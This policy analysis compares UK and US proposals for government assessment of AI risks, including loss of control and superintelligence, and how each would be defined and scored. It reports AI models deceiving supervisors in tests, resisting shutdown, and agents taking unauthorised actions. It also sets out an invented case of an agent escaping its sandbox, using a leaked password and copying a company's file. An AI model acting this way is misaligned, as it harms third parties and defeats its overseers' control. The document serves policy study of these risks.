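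### The Hawley-Blumenthal testing programme

Willis and colleagues recommended federally funded research to reduce the uncertainty. A bill introduced on 29 September 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would go further and require developers to supply the evidence. The Senate sent the bill, S. 2938, to its commerce committee. The text is in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

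The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up an evaluation programme. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations would have to take part. On request, the developer would have to hand over the model's code, training data, weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves) and details of its training. A developer that refused could not release the model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. No other mandate gives the government comparable access.

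Officials would then test each model to collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents". The bill lists several kinds:

- a loss-of-control scenario
- a risk that a foreign adversary or terrorist group could turn the system into a weapon
- a threat to critical infrastructure
- "scheming", meaning that the system deceives the people responsible for it
- significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets

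An attempt at any of these also counts, so the programme would record some near misses. The testers would have to be as skilled as serious attackers and use methods at least as strong as real-world jailbreaks, which are tricks for bypassing a model's safeguards. Outside experts would also run assessments where feasible. Each developer would get a formal report on its model.

Some of these incidents are much easier to test for than others. Testers can put a model in a simulated company a thousand times and count how often it lies to its supervisor. They cannot measure erosion of the labour market that way, because it depends on what thousands of employers do after the model's release. Even an accurate count shows only how the model behaves under test conditions. The department would need reports from companies to learn how often incidents happen in ordinary use, but the bill requires developers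 to answer requests, not to report incidents as they occur.

The programme would also have to help Congress determine whether AI systems could reach superintelligence, exceed human control or threaten humanity's existence. Because the tests would cover only existing systems, officials would need to combine the results with forecasts about future ones. The bill does not set a method for doing so. If superintelligence seemed likely, officials would have to draw up options for preventing or managing it, including nationalisation.

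The first report to Congress, which the bill calls a plan for permanent federal oversight, would be due 360 days after enactment. The Department of Energy could take 90 days to start the programme, so the report might be based on only nine months of testing. In it, the Secretary of Energy would analyse what the tests had shown about deception, self-replication, use as a weapon and the automation of AI research, then recommend standards, licensing rules and perhaps a new agency.

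At least once a year after that, the secretary would update the plan with "new insights, data, and lessons". These updates would resemble periodic risk assessments, but the secretary could comply by adding new findings without repeating any of the previous year's tests. Congress might then receive six updates and still be unable to tell whether models had become harder to control. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill does not require the plan to be published, so the public might see less of it than of the Pentagon's report.

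The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants governments to prevent the premature development of superintelligence. Its paper *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) welcomes the bill but finds two gaps. Developers would not have to disclose anything before training a model or starting to use it internally, and the required plan need not cover superintelligence developed abroad.

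The first criticism may be slightly too harsh. The bill defines a developer to include someone who takes steps to start a training run, and the duty to answer requests does not depend on release. So the department could perhaps demand information about an unreleased model, but only if it knew enough about the model to make the request. The criticism about foreign models is harder to answer, since a company that never sells in the United States has little reason to cooperate.

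The threshold of 10^26 operations may also become outdated quickly, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing. The secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it.

### What is left in the defence bill for 2027

In June, Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, filed the most ambitious reporting proposal for the fiscal 2027 defence bill, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House, 2026). It would give the Secretary of Defense 180 days to report on catastrophic risks from the Pentagon's own AI. The report would have to cover systems that resist shutdown or evade oversight, weaknesses in the means of stopping them, and risks from cyber-attacks and from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A public summary would follow within 30 days.

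Foushee combined the review with a ban on funding. The ban would bar the Pentagon from buying or using an advanced system that showed it could resist shutdown or seriously deceive its operators without human authorization, even if the attempt failed. Each year the secretary would have to certify that the ban still suited the level of risk. The definition of an advanced system started at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the threshold in S. 2938, so it would cover many more models.

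The ban might weaken the review by giving officials a strong reason not to look closely. Developers and outside researchers have already seen leading models deceive people in tests, so a thorough investigation could force the Pentagon to give up software it relies on. A report that informed a separate funding decision would create less of this pressure.

Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, made a milder proposal in the U.S. House (2026) for an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" to study what AGI would mean for national security and prepare the Pentagon for it.

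Section 1501, which came from the committee that wrote the bill, is the provision most likely to help a future assessor. As summarised in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, it would set up a programme to report, track, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Pentagon. The programme would cover development and testing as well as systems in use, so it would also record models misbehaving before deployment. It would provide evidence for a risk assessment, but would not cover incidents at private companies that did not involve the Pentagon.

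House leaders allowed debate on 320 amendments, according to MeriTalk's *NDAA FY 2027 Negotiations Delayed Due to Continued Disputes*. The House passed the bill on 22 July with the incident programme still in it, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. That article's short list of technology provisions does not include Foushee's review, which probably did not survive. Lee's *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026) explains that most Democrats voted against the whole bill because of the war in Iran. Senate Democrats had already blocked debate on their chamber's version for the same reason.

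Other bills introduced in 2026 rely mainly on companies to report. The AI Kill Switch Act, described in Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a dangerous model shut down and would require large developers to report incidents. One of its sponsors, the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, had proposed a separate federal incident-reporting system a month earlier. Politico mentions no regular government report in either proposal. Foushee's yearly certification is the clearest recurring duty on the government among the year's proposals, but it would have required much less than an annual assessment.

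The defence bill may not pass. Democrats won control of both chambers in November, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the bill's prospects uncertain. Senator Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, expected Congress to settle it together with the dispute over military spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. In early December, a headline carried alongside Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path To Get $1.5 Trillion Defense* called support for the bill "tenuous". If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends in early January 2027, the incident programme will lapse. S. 2938 will also lapse then unless it passes, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

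## What existing government risk assessments already cover

Officials in both countries can respond to calls for a new report by pointing to the ones they already write. In June 2026, Narayan told MPs that an annual report on hostile states would duplicate existing assessments. He would have a strong case for saying the same of a report on hostile use of AI, a weaker case for one on loss of control, and almost no case for one on superintelligence.

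### How the National Risk Register scores a risk

The UK's main public assessment is the National Risk Register, the published version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. The latest edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), it has 95 entries, including floods, pandemics, terrorist attacks and power cuts.

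No law requires ministers to produce either document. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 requires councils and emergency services to assess the risks in their own areas, but it does not require a national register. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) describes a rolling process for the classified assessment, in which officials reassess individual risks as the evidence changes. The public version follows at what the UK government calls "appropriate intervals", with recent editions in August 2023, 2025 and July 2026. The latest accompanied an Annual Resilience Statement to Parliament, according to Defence Online (2026).

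Each risk belongs to a department, which writes a reasonable worst-case scenario. This is the worst plausible version of the event, leaving out highly unlikely extremes. The department scores the scenario for likelihood and, separately, for impact. Panels of experts, each with an independent chair, then challenge the scores. The previous edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), sets out the scales:

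| Score | Likelihood: chance of the scenario | Impact: deaths | Impact: economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

One of the new entries in 2026 is a cyber-attack on data infrastructure. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* summarises a scenario in which a sophisticated attacker breaks into one or more UK data centres that house many companies' servers and steals customer records and trade secrets. Getting the centres working again takes days or weeks, and restoring the information could take years.

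To score the likelihood of this malicious threat, officials estimate the chance that it will happen at least once in the next two years. They use a five-year period for accidents and natural hazards, which change more slowly. For malicious threats, they weigh attackers' intent against their capability and the target's vulnerability, then express the result as a percentage. They put the chance of this one at 5–25%, which is a score of 4.

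For impact, they rate seven kinds of harm, including harm to people, the economy, essential services and security, from 0 to 5 and combine the ratings. They rated the data-centre attack "moderate", a score of 3, with up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds.

Officials also rate their confidence in each score. For a widespread digital outage, another new entry, they put the likelihood at 1% to more than 25% and the impact at moderate to catastrophic. Such wide ranges are little help in ranking the risk against others, but they avoid false precision.

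Sobel's clause gives no figures for a catastrophic risk, and these scales would have made it much clearer. On cost alone, the £32.7 million Synnovis attack he cites would score only 2, while the attack on Jaguar Land Rover would score 4. Synnovis might score higher for disruption to the health service, but under the register's method officials would have to show how they reached that score.

### Where AI appears in it

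In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, gave two reasons to think the government already covered the subject: the 2025 register referred to AI as a chronic risk, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had its own AI risk register, which included loss-of-control scenarios (Jarvis 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

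A chronic risk is a long-term problem that gradually does damage, such as climate change or antibiotic resistance. The main register covers acute risks, which are separate events that need an emergency response. None of the additions the government announced in July 2026 was a loss-of-control scenario. AI appears mainly as something that worsens other risks, for example by making cyber-attacks faster and easier to launch. Departments must show how chronic risks, including AI, affect each acute risk they are responsible for.

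The UK government assesses chronic risks in a separate document, the *Chronic risks analysis*, which was first published on 8 July 2025 and covers 26 risks. Its four pages on AI deal with biased decisions, lost jobs, fraud, disinformation, cyber-attacks and the possible use of frontier AI to design biological weapons. They include a general warning that AI may advance faster than safety measures, but they do not discuss loss of control or superintelligence, the subject Jarvis was asked about when he cited the document.

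However, the analysis covers hostile use more broadly than Sobel's clause, whose definition of an emergency would exclude a biological attack. The government plans another edition before the end of this Parliament, possibly as late as 2029.

Jarvis's other reference, to DSIT's register, is more relevant. The register appears to be an internal document, and he gave no likelihoods or conclusions from it. According to the House of Lords Library, DSIT set up an internal team called the Central AI Risk Function in autumn 2023 to work with AISI on reducing such risks. Because DSIT no longer exists, a future minister would first need to find out who keeps the register up to date.

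The classified National Security Risk Assessment might also contain a loss-of-control scenario, since the government leaves some highly sensitive risks out of the public version and groups others together. But Jarvis referred the MP to DSIT's register rather than the classified assessment, which suggests that the assessment has no such scenario.

The Cabinet Office checks the country's readiness for emergencies by reviewing 23 response capabilities against a set of reasonable worst-case scenarios. If loss of control is not among those scenarios, officials have less reason to ask whether the capabilities would work against it. Their plans for consequences that many emergencies share, such as power cuts and mass casualties, would still be of some use. But a plan for restoring power after a storm does not need to account for software that might interfere with the repairs.

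### Why the method struggles with loss of control

Treating AI as a chronic risk makes sense for the passive route to loss of control, where people gradually stop checking what their systems do, but much less sense for the active route. If a model broke out of its test environment and disabled a hospital network, the government would need to respond within hours, as it would to any other acute risk.

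Officials would then have to choose between the register's two methods, one for attacks and one for accidents. Neither fits an escaped model well, since the model isn't a human attacker and its escape isn't quite an accident. The method for accidents relies on data and modelling, but there is no record of catastrophic losses of control to supply the data. RAND gave no figure for AI in 2024 for the same reason.

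The method for assessing attacks, which considers capability, vulnerability and intent, is probably the better starting point. Capability evaluations already exist for AI, and tests of safeguards show how vulnerable the defences are. Propensity evaluations could take the place of intent. An assessor could report on all three without claiming to know the overall probability. Converting them into a percentage would be much harder, because intelligence agencies can compare a new terrorist plot with many earlier ones but have nothing similar for AI.

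The choice of scenario is another difficulty. Before 2023 the government based its pandemic scenario on influenza, assuming that a flu plan would also work for most other diseases that spread easily through the air. After Covid-19 it widened its approach to cover all five routes by which diseases spread. The Cabinet Office is now considering whether to use several scenarios for a single risk, and will introduce changes from 2027. *Building resilience*, the Royal Academy of Engineering's review of the method behind the classified assessment, had recommended using scenarios to explore uncertainty.

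Experts do not agree on a standard case of loss of control. One assessor might imagine a model that copies itself onto rented servers and commits fraud, while another might imagine humans losing control of everything. The instruction to exclude highly unlikely extremes doesn't resolve this, because experts disagree about which outcomes are highly unlikely.

The impact scale is also capped too low. Any event that kills more than 1,000 people gets the top score for deaths, so a disaster that killed 1,500 people would score the same as one that killed everyone in the country. This matters little for planning ambulances and hospital beds, but it matters a great deal when legislators decide how much to spend on preventing the worst case.

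### What other assessors do instead

The UK government stopped scoring chronic risks because officials judged that probabilities were less useful for problems that last for decades. Instead, they reviewed the evidence, held workshops on possible futures and mapped how each risk could affect others. These methods show policymakers what might happen, but don't show whether the danger has grown since last year.

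The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* takes a similar approach. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) describes five futures, ranging from slower progress than expected to a take-off that brings strong growth, widespread job losses and "severe risks". A department can check whether a policy would work in all five without deciding which is most likely. The take-off scenario is probably the closest the government has come to a public assessment of superintelligence, but *AI Scenarios 2030* is not a statement of government policy. Officials wrote an earlier set of scenarios in 2023 but did not publish it until April 2025, a delay that a six-monthly timetable would not allow.

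The AI Security Institute (AISI) measures abilities that a system would need before it could escape control. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which first appeared in December 2025, draws on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems. The report covers cyber-attacks, chemistry, biology and safeguards, and has a chapter on loss of control. For that chapter, AISI tracks three kinds of task: tests of basic skills that more dangerous abilities depend on, simplified AI research, and simplified versions of a model copying itself to other computers. Progress on AI research is also relevant to superintelligence, because a system that could do AI research well might speed up the development of its successors.

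This assessment contains the most direct evidence on loss of control of any published UK assessment. It has two main weaknesses as a guide to national risk. Success on a simplified task does not show how likely an escape is or how much harm it would do, and no law sets a date for the next edition. AISI also publishes important findings separately. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI's July account of 19 cases in which AI agents under test took unauthorised action against real systems or people. A legislator who relied on the main report would have to find such accounts independently and work out how they affect its conclusions.

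In January 2024 and May 2025, the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published assessments of how AI would affect cyber threats. It expresses probability using a scale shared by UK intelligence analysts, on which "realistic probability" means 40–50% and "likely" means 55–75%. In the second assessment, it judged that fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027. About a year later, roughly 700 of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face without a person directing them. The judgement may have been reasonable at the time, but it needed revisiting well before 2027.

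American intelligence agencies make similar judgements in their Annual Threat Assessment, which has a much firmer legal basis. The intelligence authorization act for fiscal 2021 requires the Director of National Intelligence to send Congress an unclassified assessment of worldwide threats every year, with a classified annex if necessary. Duley's guide to the March 2026 edition, *2026 Annual Threat Assessment*, mentions its findings on AI, quantum computing and hackers who gain access to American infrastructure ahead of an attack. The assessment is mostly about foreign states and groups, so a model that escaped from a company in California would not fit easily within its scope.

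The American law requires a report on threats in general and lets the agencies choose the subjects. In 2025 they left out climate change, and Senator Angus King of Maine complained that every previous edition he had seen had included it. Under a duty to report on AI, agencies could likewise leave out loss of control and superintelligence unless the text named both risks, as Sobel's clause does.

The *International AI Safety Report* is the broadest of these assessments. Thirty countries agreed to create it at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. Academics write it by reviewing published research, and the UK government says that neither governments nor companies influenced the content of the first full edition, in 2025. The House of Lords Library quotes that edition's finding that some systems had begun to show "rudimentary versions" of abilities that could undermine oversight. The academics could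 not say how quickly those abilities would improve or whether systems would use them.

The International AI Safety Report had an update in October 2025 and a second full edition in February 2026. Schwab and colleagues cite the 2026 edition on AI help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking, and AI behaviour that resists correction or shutdown. A UK minister could use much of this material. However, the report can draw only on published research, while a minister also has intelligence and AISI's private test results. And because the report is independent, no government has to say whether it agrees with it.

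### What a new duty would add

The table compares these assessments with the three compulsory subjects in Sobel's clause.

| Assessment | Hostile use of AI | Cyber-attacks by autonomous AI | AI that escapes oversight, including superintelligence | How often | Required by law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Risk Register | Yes, as part of other risks | Partly | No separate entry announced | No fixed interval; latest July 2026 | No |
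| National Security Risk Assessment (classified) | Yes | Not public | Not public | Rolling updates | No |
| Chronic Risks Analysis | Yes, including biological weapons | Partly | No | Once so far, in July 2025 | No |
| DSIT's AI risk register | Yes, according to ministers | Not public | Loss-of-control scenarios, with no public detail | Not public | No |
| Frontier AI Trends Report | Yes | Yes | Loss of control; superintelligence indirectly | No fixed interval; first in December 2025 | No |
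| National Cyber Security Centre assessments | Cyber-attacks only | Yes | No | No fixed interval; January 2024 and May 2025 | No |
| US Annual Threat Assessment | Yes, by foreign states and groups | Partly | Not a required subject | Every year | Yes |
| International AI Safety Report | Yes | Yes | Loss of control; superintelligence indirectly | About once a year, with updates | No |

A new duty would mostly formalise what officials already do to assess hostile uses of AI. It could still improve on the register, which gives one score for an attack on data centres whether or not the attackers use AI. If that score rose in the next edition, readers would not know how much of the increase was due to AI.

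The government already has AISI's tests and the National Cyber Security Centre's judgements on autonomous cyber-attacks, but they appear on different timetables. A statutory duty would require someone to combine them by a fixed date. The extra work would be modest, and the result would probably be more useful than either source alone.

Relative to the amount of work already done, the argument that a reporting duty would duplicate existing work is weakest for loss of control. Officials have written scenarios and AISI has test results, but the government has not published its own judgement of the risk. The duty would therefore formalise evidence collection and fill a gap in public reporting. If DSIT's register is as thorough as Jarvis implied, the minister would already have much of the material for a first report.

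A statutory assessment would need mostly new work on superintelligence. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told the Lords in January 2026 that AISI helped the government identify emerging risks, which would include "pathways towards any kind of superintelligence". She also said people still disagreed about what the word meant and whether anyone could build such a system. When an MP asked what assessment the government had made of advanced AI, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government was preparing for the possibility of very rapid progress. Neither answer included a published assessment that Parliament could examine.

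The government has recently assessed another danger with little precedent, the worldwide collapse of ecosystems. According to the Cabinet Office, officials combined scientific evidence, structured expert judgement and national-security analysis, then commissioned three years of research into indicators and early warnings. A first report on superintelligence could use the same method, but a minister required to report every six months would need some usable indicators long before a three-year programme finished.

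The weak legal basis of the UK's assessments is common elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues examined rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions outside the United States and China, and found that only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Almost none of the bodies that tested AI had the power to act on what they found. A reporting duty would make it harder for a minister to ignore AISI's results, though it would not give the institute the power to act on them.

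## Defining loss of control and superintelligence so they can be assessed

A minister who had to publish the government's first judgement on loss of control and superintelligence would need to decide what both terms cover before collecting any evidence. Legislators have already written several definitions, which differ so much that an event can count as a loss of control under an American bill but not under the matching part of Sobel's clause. An assessor has to turn each phrase in the mandate into a question they could answer using a test, a record of incidents or a panel of experts.

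### Four legal wordings of superintelligence

Two of the wordings come from mandates for government reports (new clause 12 and S. 2938), and the other two come from proposed bans. In September 2026 Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted. Bills from individual MPs very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The same month, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in Congress. According to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, the two versions are S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, and both are in committee.

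Some of the criteria in these texts concern a system's capability compared with people's. Others concern its autonomy (how far it can act without human direction or control) or the effect it could have on the world.

| Text | Capability | Autonomy | Effect | What a system must meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New clause 12 (UK) | None | Acts autonomously and can escape human oversight | Can compromise national security and upend international stability | Everything listed, or possibly just a description as "superintelligent AI" |
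| S. 2938 (US) | Matches or exceeds people across most domains or tasks | Works for long stretches on broad goals; could change itself in ways that might evade control | Substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity | Everything listed |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US), as its sponsors describe it | Exceeds people across most domains | None | Could destroy or disempower humanity | Either one |
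| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK) | None | None stated separately | Can seriously damage UK security by defeating public authorities | The effect |

Capability looks the easiest to assess, because evaluators can compare an AI's scores with people's. But small changes in wording can change which systems qualify as superintelligence. On 3 September, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defined superintelligence to include AI that can match or exceed people across "a broad range of domains or tasks". Chatbots already on sale might meet that test. By 23 September, the definition required AI to exceed people across "most domains", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

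Suppose officials divide mental work into 20 domains, and the best model beats people in nine and equals them in another four. The model would meet the capability condition in S. 2938, which counts all 13 domains, but fail the later Sanders-Casar test, which counts only the nine. The result would also depend on who drew up the list and whether "human" performance means that of an average adult or a specialist, neither of which S. 2938 specifies. The bill also covers AI that someone could "easily" modify to have the listed characteristics, so officials would have to test a model both as sold and after giving it extra tools or training.

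Computing power is much easier to measure, but the American bills use it only to decide which advanced systems to regulate. The Sanders-Casar bill sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, according to Landes, a tenth of the figure in S. 2938.

Evaluators can measure autonomy fairly directly, for instance by finding the longest task a system can finish without help. S. 2938 refers to "long stretches of time" without saying whether that means hours or months. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, in a draft from before Sobel introduced the bill, has the most usable test, which it applies to a list of dangerous "precursor skills" such as hacking. A system has such a skill "independently" if people play only a nominal part in using it, or if they only supply resources and access or follow the system's instructions. Someone who rents a server because an AI asked for one is therefore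 not directing the AI. New clause 12 uses "autonomously" without defining it, and a minister could borrow this definition.

Legislators fear an AI's effects most, but effects are also the hardest thing to test. The ControlAI draft defines a superintelligence as a system that can seriously damage UK security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the government, armed forces, intelligence services and police. The draft makes no comparison with human intelligence, so a system could qualify even if it were much worse than people at some tasks. Nobody can safely test whether an AI could defeat the army, but officials could test the skills involved and run exercises, such as one in which a team playing the AI tries to stop the police from shutting down a data centre. They would still have to judge whether the results showed a capacity for serious damage.

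Sobel's new clause 12 has the least workable wording of the four. It says the minister must report on progress towards AI able to "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Because of the "and", the minister could choose to report on a system that could evade its operators and cut off the country's electricity, but would not have to unless the system could also upend international stability.

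Sobel then adds systems "described as" superintelligent AI, without saying who must describe them that way. A company could bring its product within the clause by advertising it as superintelligent, or perhaps keep it out by choosing another word. In September President Trump announced that he had told his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents. He thought the word "artificial" made it sound fake, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Read literally, the British clause would then cover any AI system, even a spam filter, that an American official had described using the new term. A minister could avoid this by specifying a definition. The one in S. 2938 would probably work best, because officials could report on each of its three conditions even if no system met them all.

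Officials could treat the rest of the British wording in the same way, with a separate question for each condition:

- For "autonomously", did a person direct the important steps?
- For "compromise national security", how would the harm score for security on the National Risk Register's impact scale?
- For "escape human oversight", how long did systems act in tests and real incidents before anyone noticed?
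- For "upend international stability", what do diplomats and intelligence analysts think the system could do, and where do they disagree?

Evidence is most useful for answering the question about oversight. Any answer to the question about international stability will remain a matter of opinion, and the minister should say so.

### What counts as a loss of control

S. 2938 sets a very low bar. In the text published by AGORA, any one of seven kinds of behaviour is enough. An AI system meets the definition if it:

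- disobeys its instructions or programming
- breaks rules set by its designers or operators
- alters operational rules or safety constraints without authorization
- goes beyond its intended scope
- pursues goals that its designers or operators did not intend
- subverts oversight or shutdown
- "otherwise" behaves unpredictably in a way that harms humanity

Only the last item mentions harm. A customer-service chatbot that offers a discount after its operator told it not to would meet the definition. A lawyer might argue that "otherwise" implies that the first six behaviours must harm humanity too, but the bill doesn't explicitly require that.

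Other definitions start from what people can still do about the system. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), researchers at Apollo Research, compared many definitions of loss of control in *The Loss of Control Playbook* and found no agreed meaning. Other industries offered little help, because in aviation the term can refer to an aircraft leaving its intended flight path, and in cyber-security to unauthorised access to personal data. Within AI, researchers disagree about whether the system must be more intelligent than people. Some write about losing control, while others write about losing oversight. The difference matters because operators may be unaware of what a system is doing and still be able to stop it once they find out.

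Researchers also disagree about whether an event counts as loss of control if people can regain it. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers must assess and reduce the risk of people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix and colleagues read this as including losses that can be reversed. The International AI Safety Report counts only cases with no clear path to regaining control. If engineers needed a month to stop a system but always knew how to do it, the event might qualify under the code but not under the report's definition.

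Stix and colleagues propose degrees of loss of control instead of a single threshold. They rate events on severity, which is how many people are affected and how badly, and on persistence, which is how hard it is to interrupt the harm.

- A **deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. Its economic cost is below the level at which American officials treat an event as a national one.
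- A **bounded loss of control** causes great damage or suffering. People can contain it, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- A **strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

They based these degrees on 12 scenarios from earlier research and stress that the boundaries are not exact. They used economic impact to measure both severity and persistence, which makes it hard to see where the two differ. If nobody could remove an AI from the internet but it had so far done little damage, the incident would look minor, although it might be the most important event of the year.

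The degrees also leave gaps. A system that permanently took over a government without killing anyone would be too persistent for the middle degree and perhaps not severe enough for the top one. Stix and colleagues also excluded human disempowerment because it was too uncertain, so their degrees fit poorly with cases where people gradually stop exercising oversight.

### One incident under every definition

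An invented case shows how much the choice of definition matters. A British developer is testing an AI agent on a hard programming task in a sealed environment. The agent reaches the internet through a badly configured connection, uses a leaked password to enter a freight company's server, and copies a file that helps with the task. Three days later an engineer notices the traffic and stops the agent, which does not resist. The freight company spends £200,000 checking its systems. MeriTalk reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed incidents of this general kind in 2026.

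| Definition | Does the case meet it? | Reason | What a report would record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control, S. 2938 | Yes | The agent went beyond its intended scope | One adverse incident |
| Loss of control, EU code | Probably not | The engineer could stop the agent as soon as anyone noticed | Evidence about the risk |
| Loss of control, International AI Safety Report | No | There was a clear way to regain control | No loss of control |
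| Degrees in the Playbook | Lowest degree | The cost was small and containment was easy | One deviation |
| Third compulsory subject, new clause 12 | No | The agent escaped oversight but showed no ability to compromise national security or upend international stability | Nothing under this subject |
| Superintelligence, S. 2938 | No | The agent worked alone for three days but did not modify itself | Partial evidence on autonomy |
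| Superintelligence, Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Not on this evidence | One break-in does not show that an AI exceeds people in most domains | Nothing |
| Superintelligence, Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | Not on this evidence | The agent got past a company's defences, not those of a public authority | Nothing |

The minister would still have to consider the case under another of new clause 12's compulsory subjects, the capabilities of autonomous AI for cyber-attacks. But the part on AI that escapes oversight might omit an agent that had escaped oversight for three days.

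Whether this was a loss of control under the EU code is debatable. People could have shut the agent down at any time, but for three days nobody knew they needed to. An assessor who considered only whether people had the ability to shut it down would record no loss of control, while one who asked whether anyone was in a position to use that ability would record a short one.

Different facts would change the result under some definitions but not others. If a firewall had blocked the agent at the first step, the attempt would still count under S. 2938 but not under most of the other definitions. If the agent had copied itself to computers in four countries, and removing it had taken six weeks and cost £2 billion, the incident would have been a bounded loss of control and would probably have met the EU code's definition too. The third subject in new clause 12 still might not apply, because an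 expensive clean-up would not necessarily upend international stability.

The Sanders-Casar bill has a separate ban that might apply sooner. Roll Call reports that it covers systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive people or modify their own functions. If the agent had lied to the engineer about where it found the file, the developer could have violated this ban, even though the agent was nowhere near superintelligent. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, also lists the ability to subvert shutdown commands among these characteristics, which the agent did not show.

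### Choosing a definition for a report

Under a definition as broad as the one in S. 2938, trivial incidents would far outnumber serious ones. If the count rose from 10,000 to 20,000 in six months, AI might have become harder to control, or twice as many firms might be using it. Stix and colleagues warn that "crying wolf" over minor events could make people sceptical of the whole subject. Readers would soon lose interest if a government announced thousands of losses of control twice a year with no visible consequences.

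A narrow definition of loss of control is less useful in a report meant to give early warning. Under it, a minister could truthfully report that no loss of control had occurred even if AI agents escaped more often and for longer each year. If a loss of control under that definition caused human extinction, no government would survive to report it.

Bans need narrower definitions than reports do. The Sanders-Casar bill would allow prison terms of up to 20 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), and the ControlAI draft allows life sentences. Researchers facing such penalties need to know exactly what is illegal, whereas including a doubtful case in a report only adds a paragraph. If a ban were in force, officials might also hesitate to call a model superintelligent, because they would in effect be accusing its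 developer of a crime. The assessment should therefore have its own definition, even if Parliament or Congress later passes a ban.

The most workable approach is to count a broad range of events, grade each one, and publish the definition in every report, with the questions and evidence officials used to apply it. The ControlAI draft contains a useful model. Before making rules about precursor skills, the minister would have to give Parliament a statement of how AI development could improve those skills and what evidence supported the rules. The minister would then have to review the statement at least every six months.

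Officials could base the grades on the Playbook's degrees, adding one at the bottom for blocked attempts and another below extinction for permanent harm. They should record severity and persistence separately. In the UK, severity could follow the National Risk Register's scales for deaths and cost, with a further level for disasters far above the register's cap. A simple measure of persistence is the time from a system's first unauthorised action until people stop it. The freight company's £200,000 loss would fall below the register's lowest band for cost, but the three-day duration would still be worth recording. If similar agents ran for two weeks the following year, readers would learn that developers were getting slower at catching them, even if the cost had not changed.

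Definitions will change as the technology does. When one changes, officials should publish figures under both the old and new versions for at least a few reports, so that readers don't mistake the new definition for a change in AI. In the example with 20 domains, changing "match or exceed" to "exceed" would cut the total from 13 to nine even if AI stayed the same. Officials should also keep the basic facts of every incident, including what the system did, how long it ran and who stopped it, so that their successors can regrade old cases under a new definition.

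## Assessing hostile use and autonomous cyber-attacks

Hostile use of AI and autonomous cyber-attacks, the first two compulsory subjects in Sobel's clause, are easier to define than loss of control because they involve familiar harms such as theft, fraud and sabotage. The hard part is estimating how much AI adds to those harms. An assessor can use the same steps for both subjects: list the possible attackers; judge their intentions, abilities and access to AI; estimate how much AI would help them; then rate how likely a particular attack is and how much harm it would do.

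### Attackers and their access to AI

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) already publishes descriptions of the main state attackers. Its 2025 review, summarised in The Independent's *China and Russia posing ‘significant threat’ to UK after record online attacks*, called China highly sophisticated and Russia capable but irresponsible. Iran was active mostly in the Middle East, and North Korea mainly wanted money and intelligence. Hackers linked to all four countries were using large language models to avoid detection.

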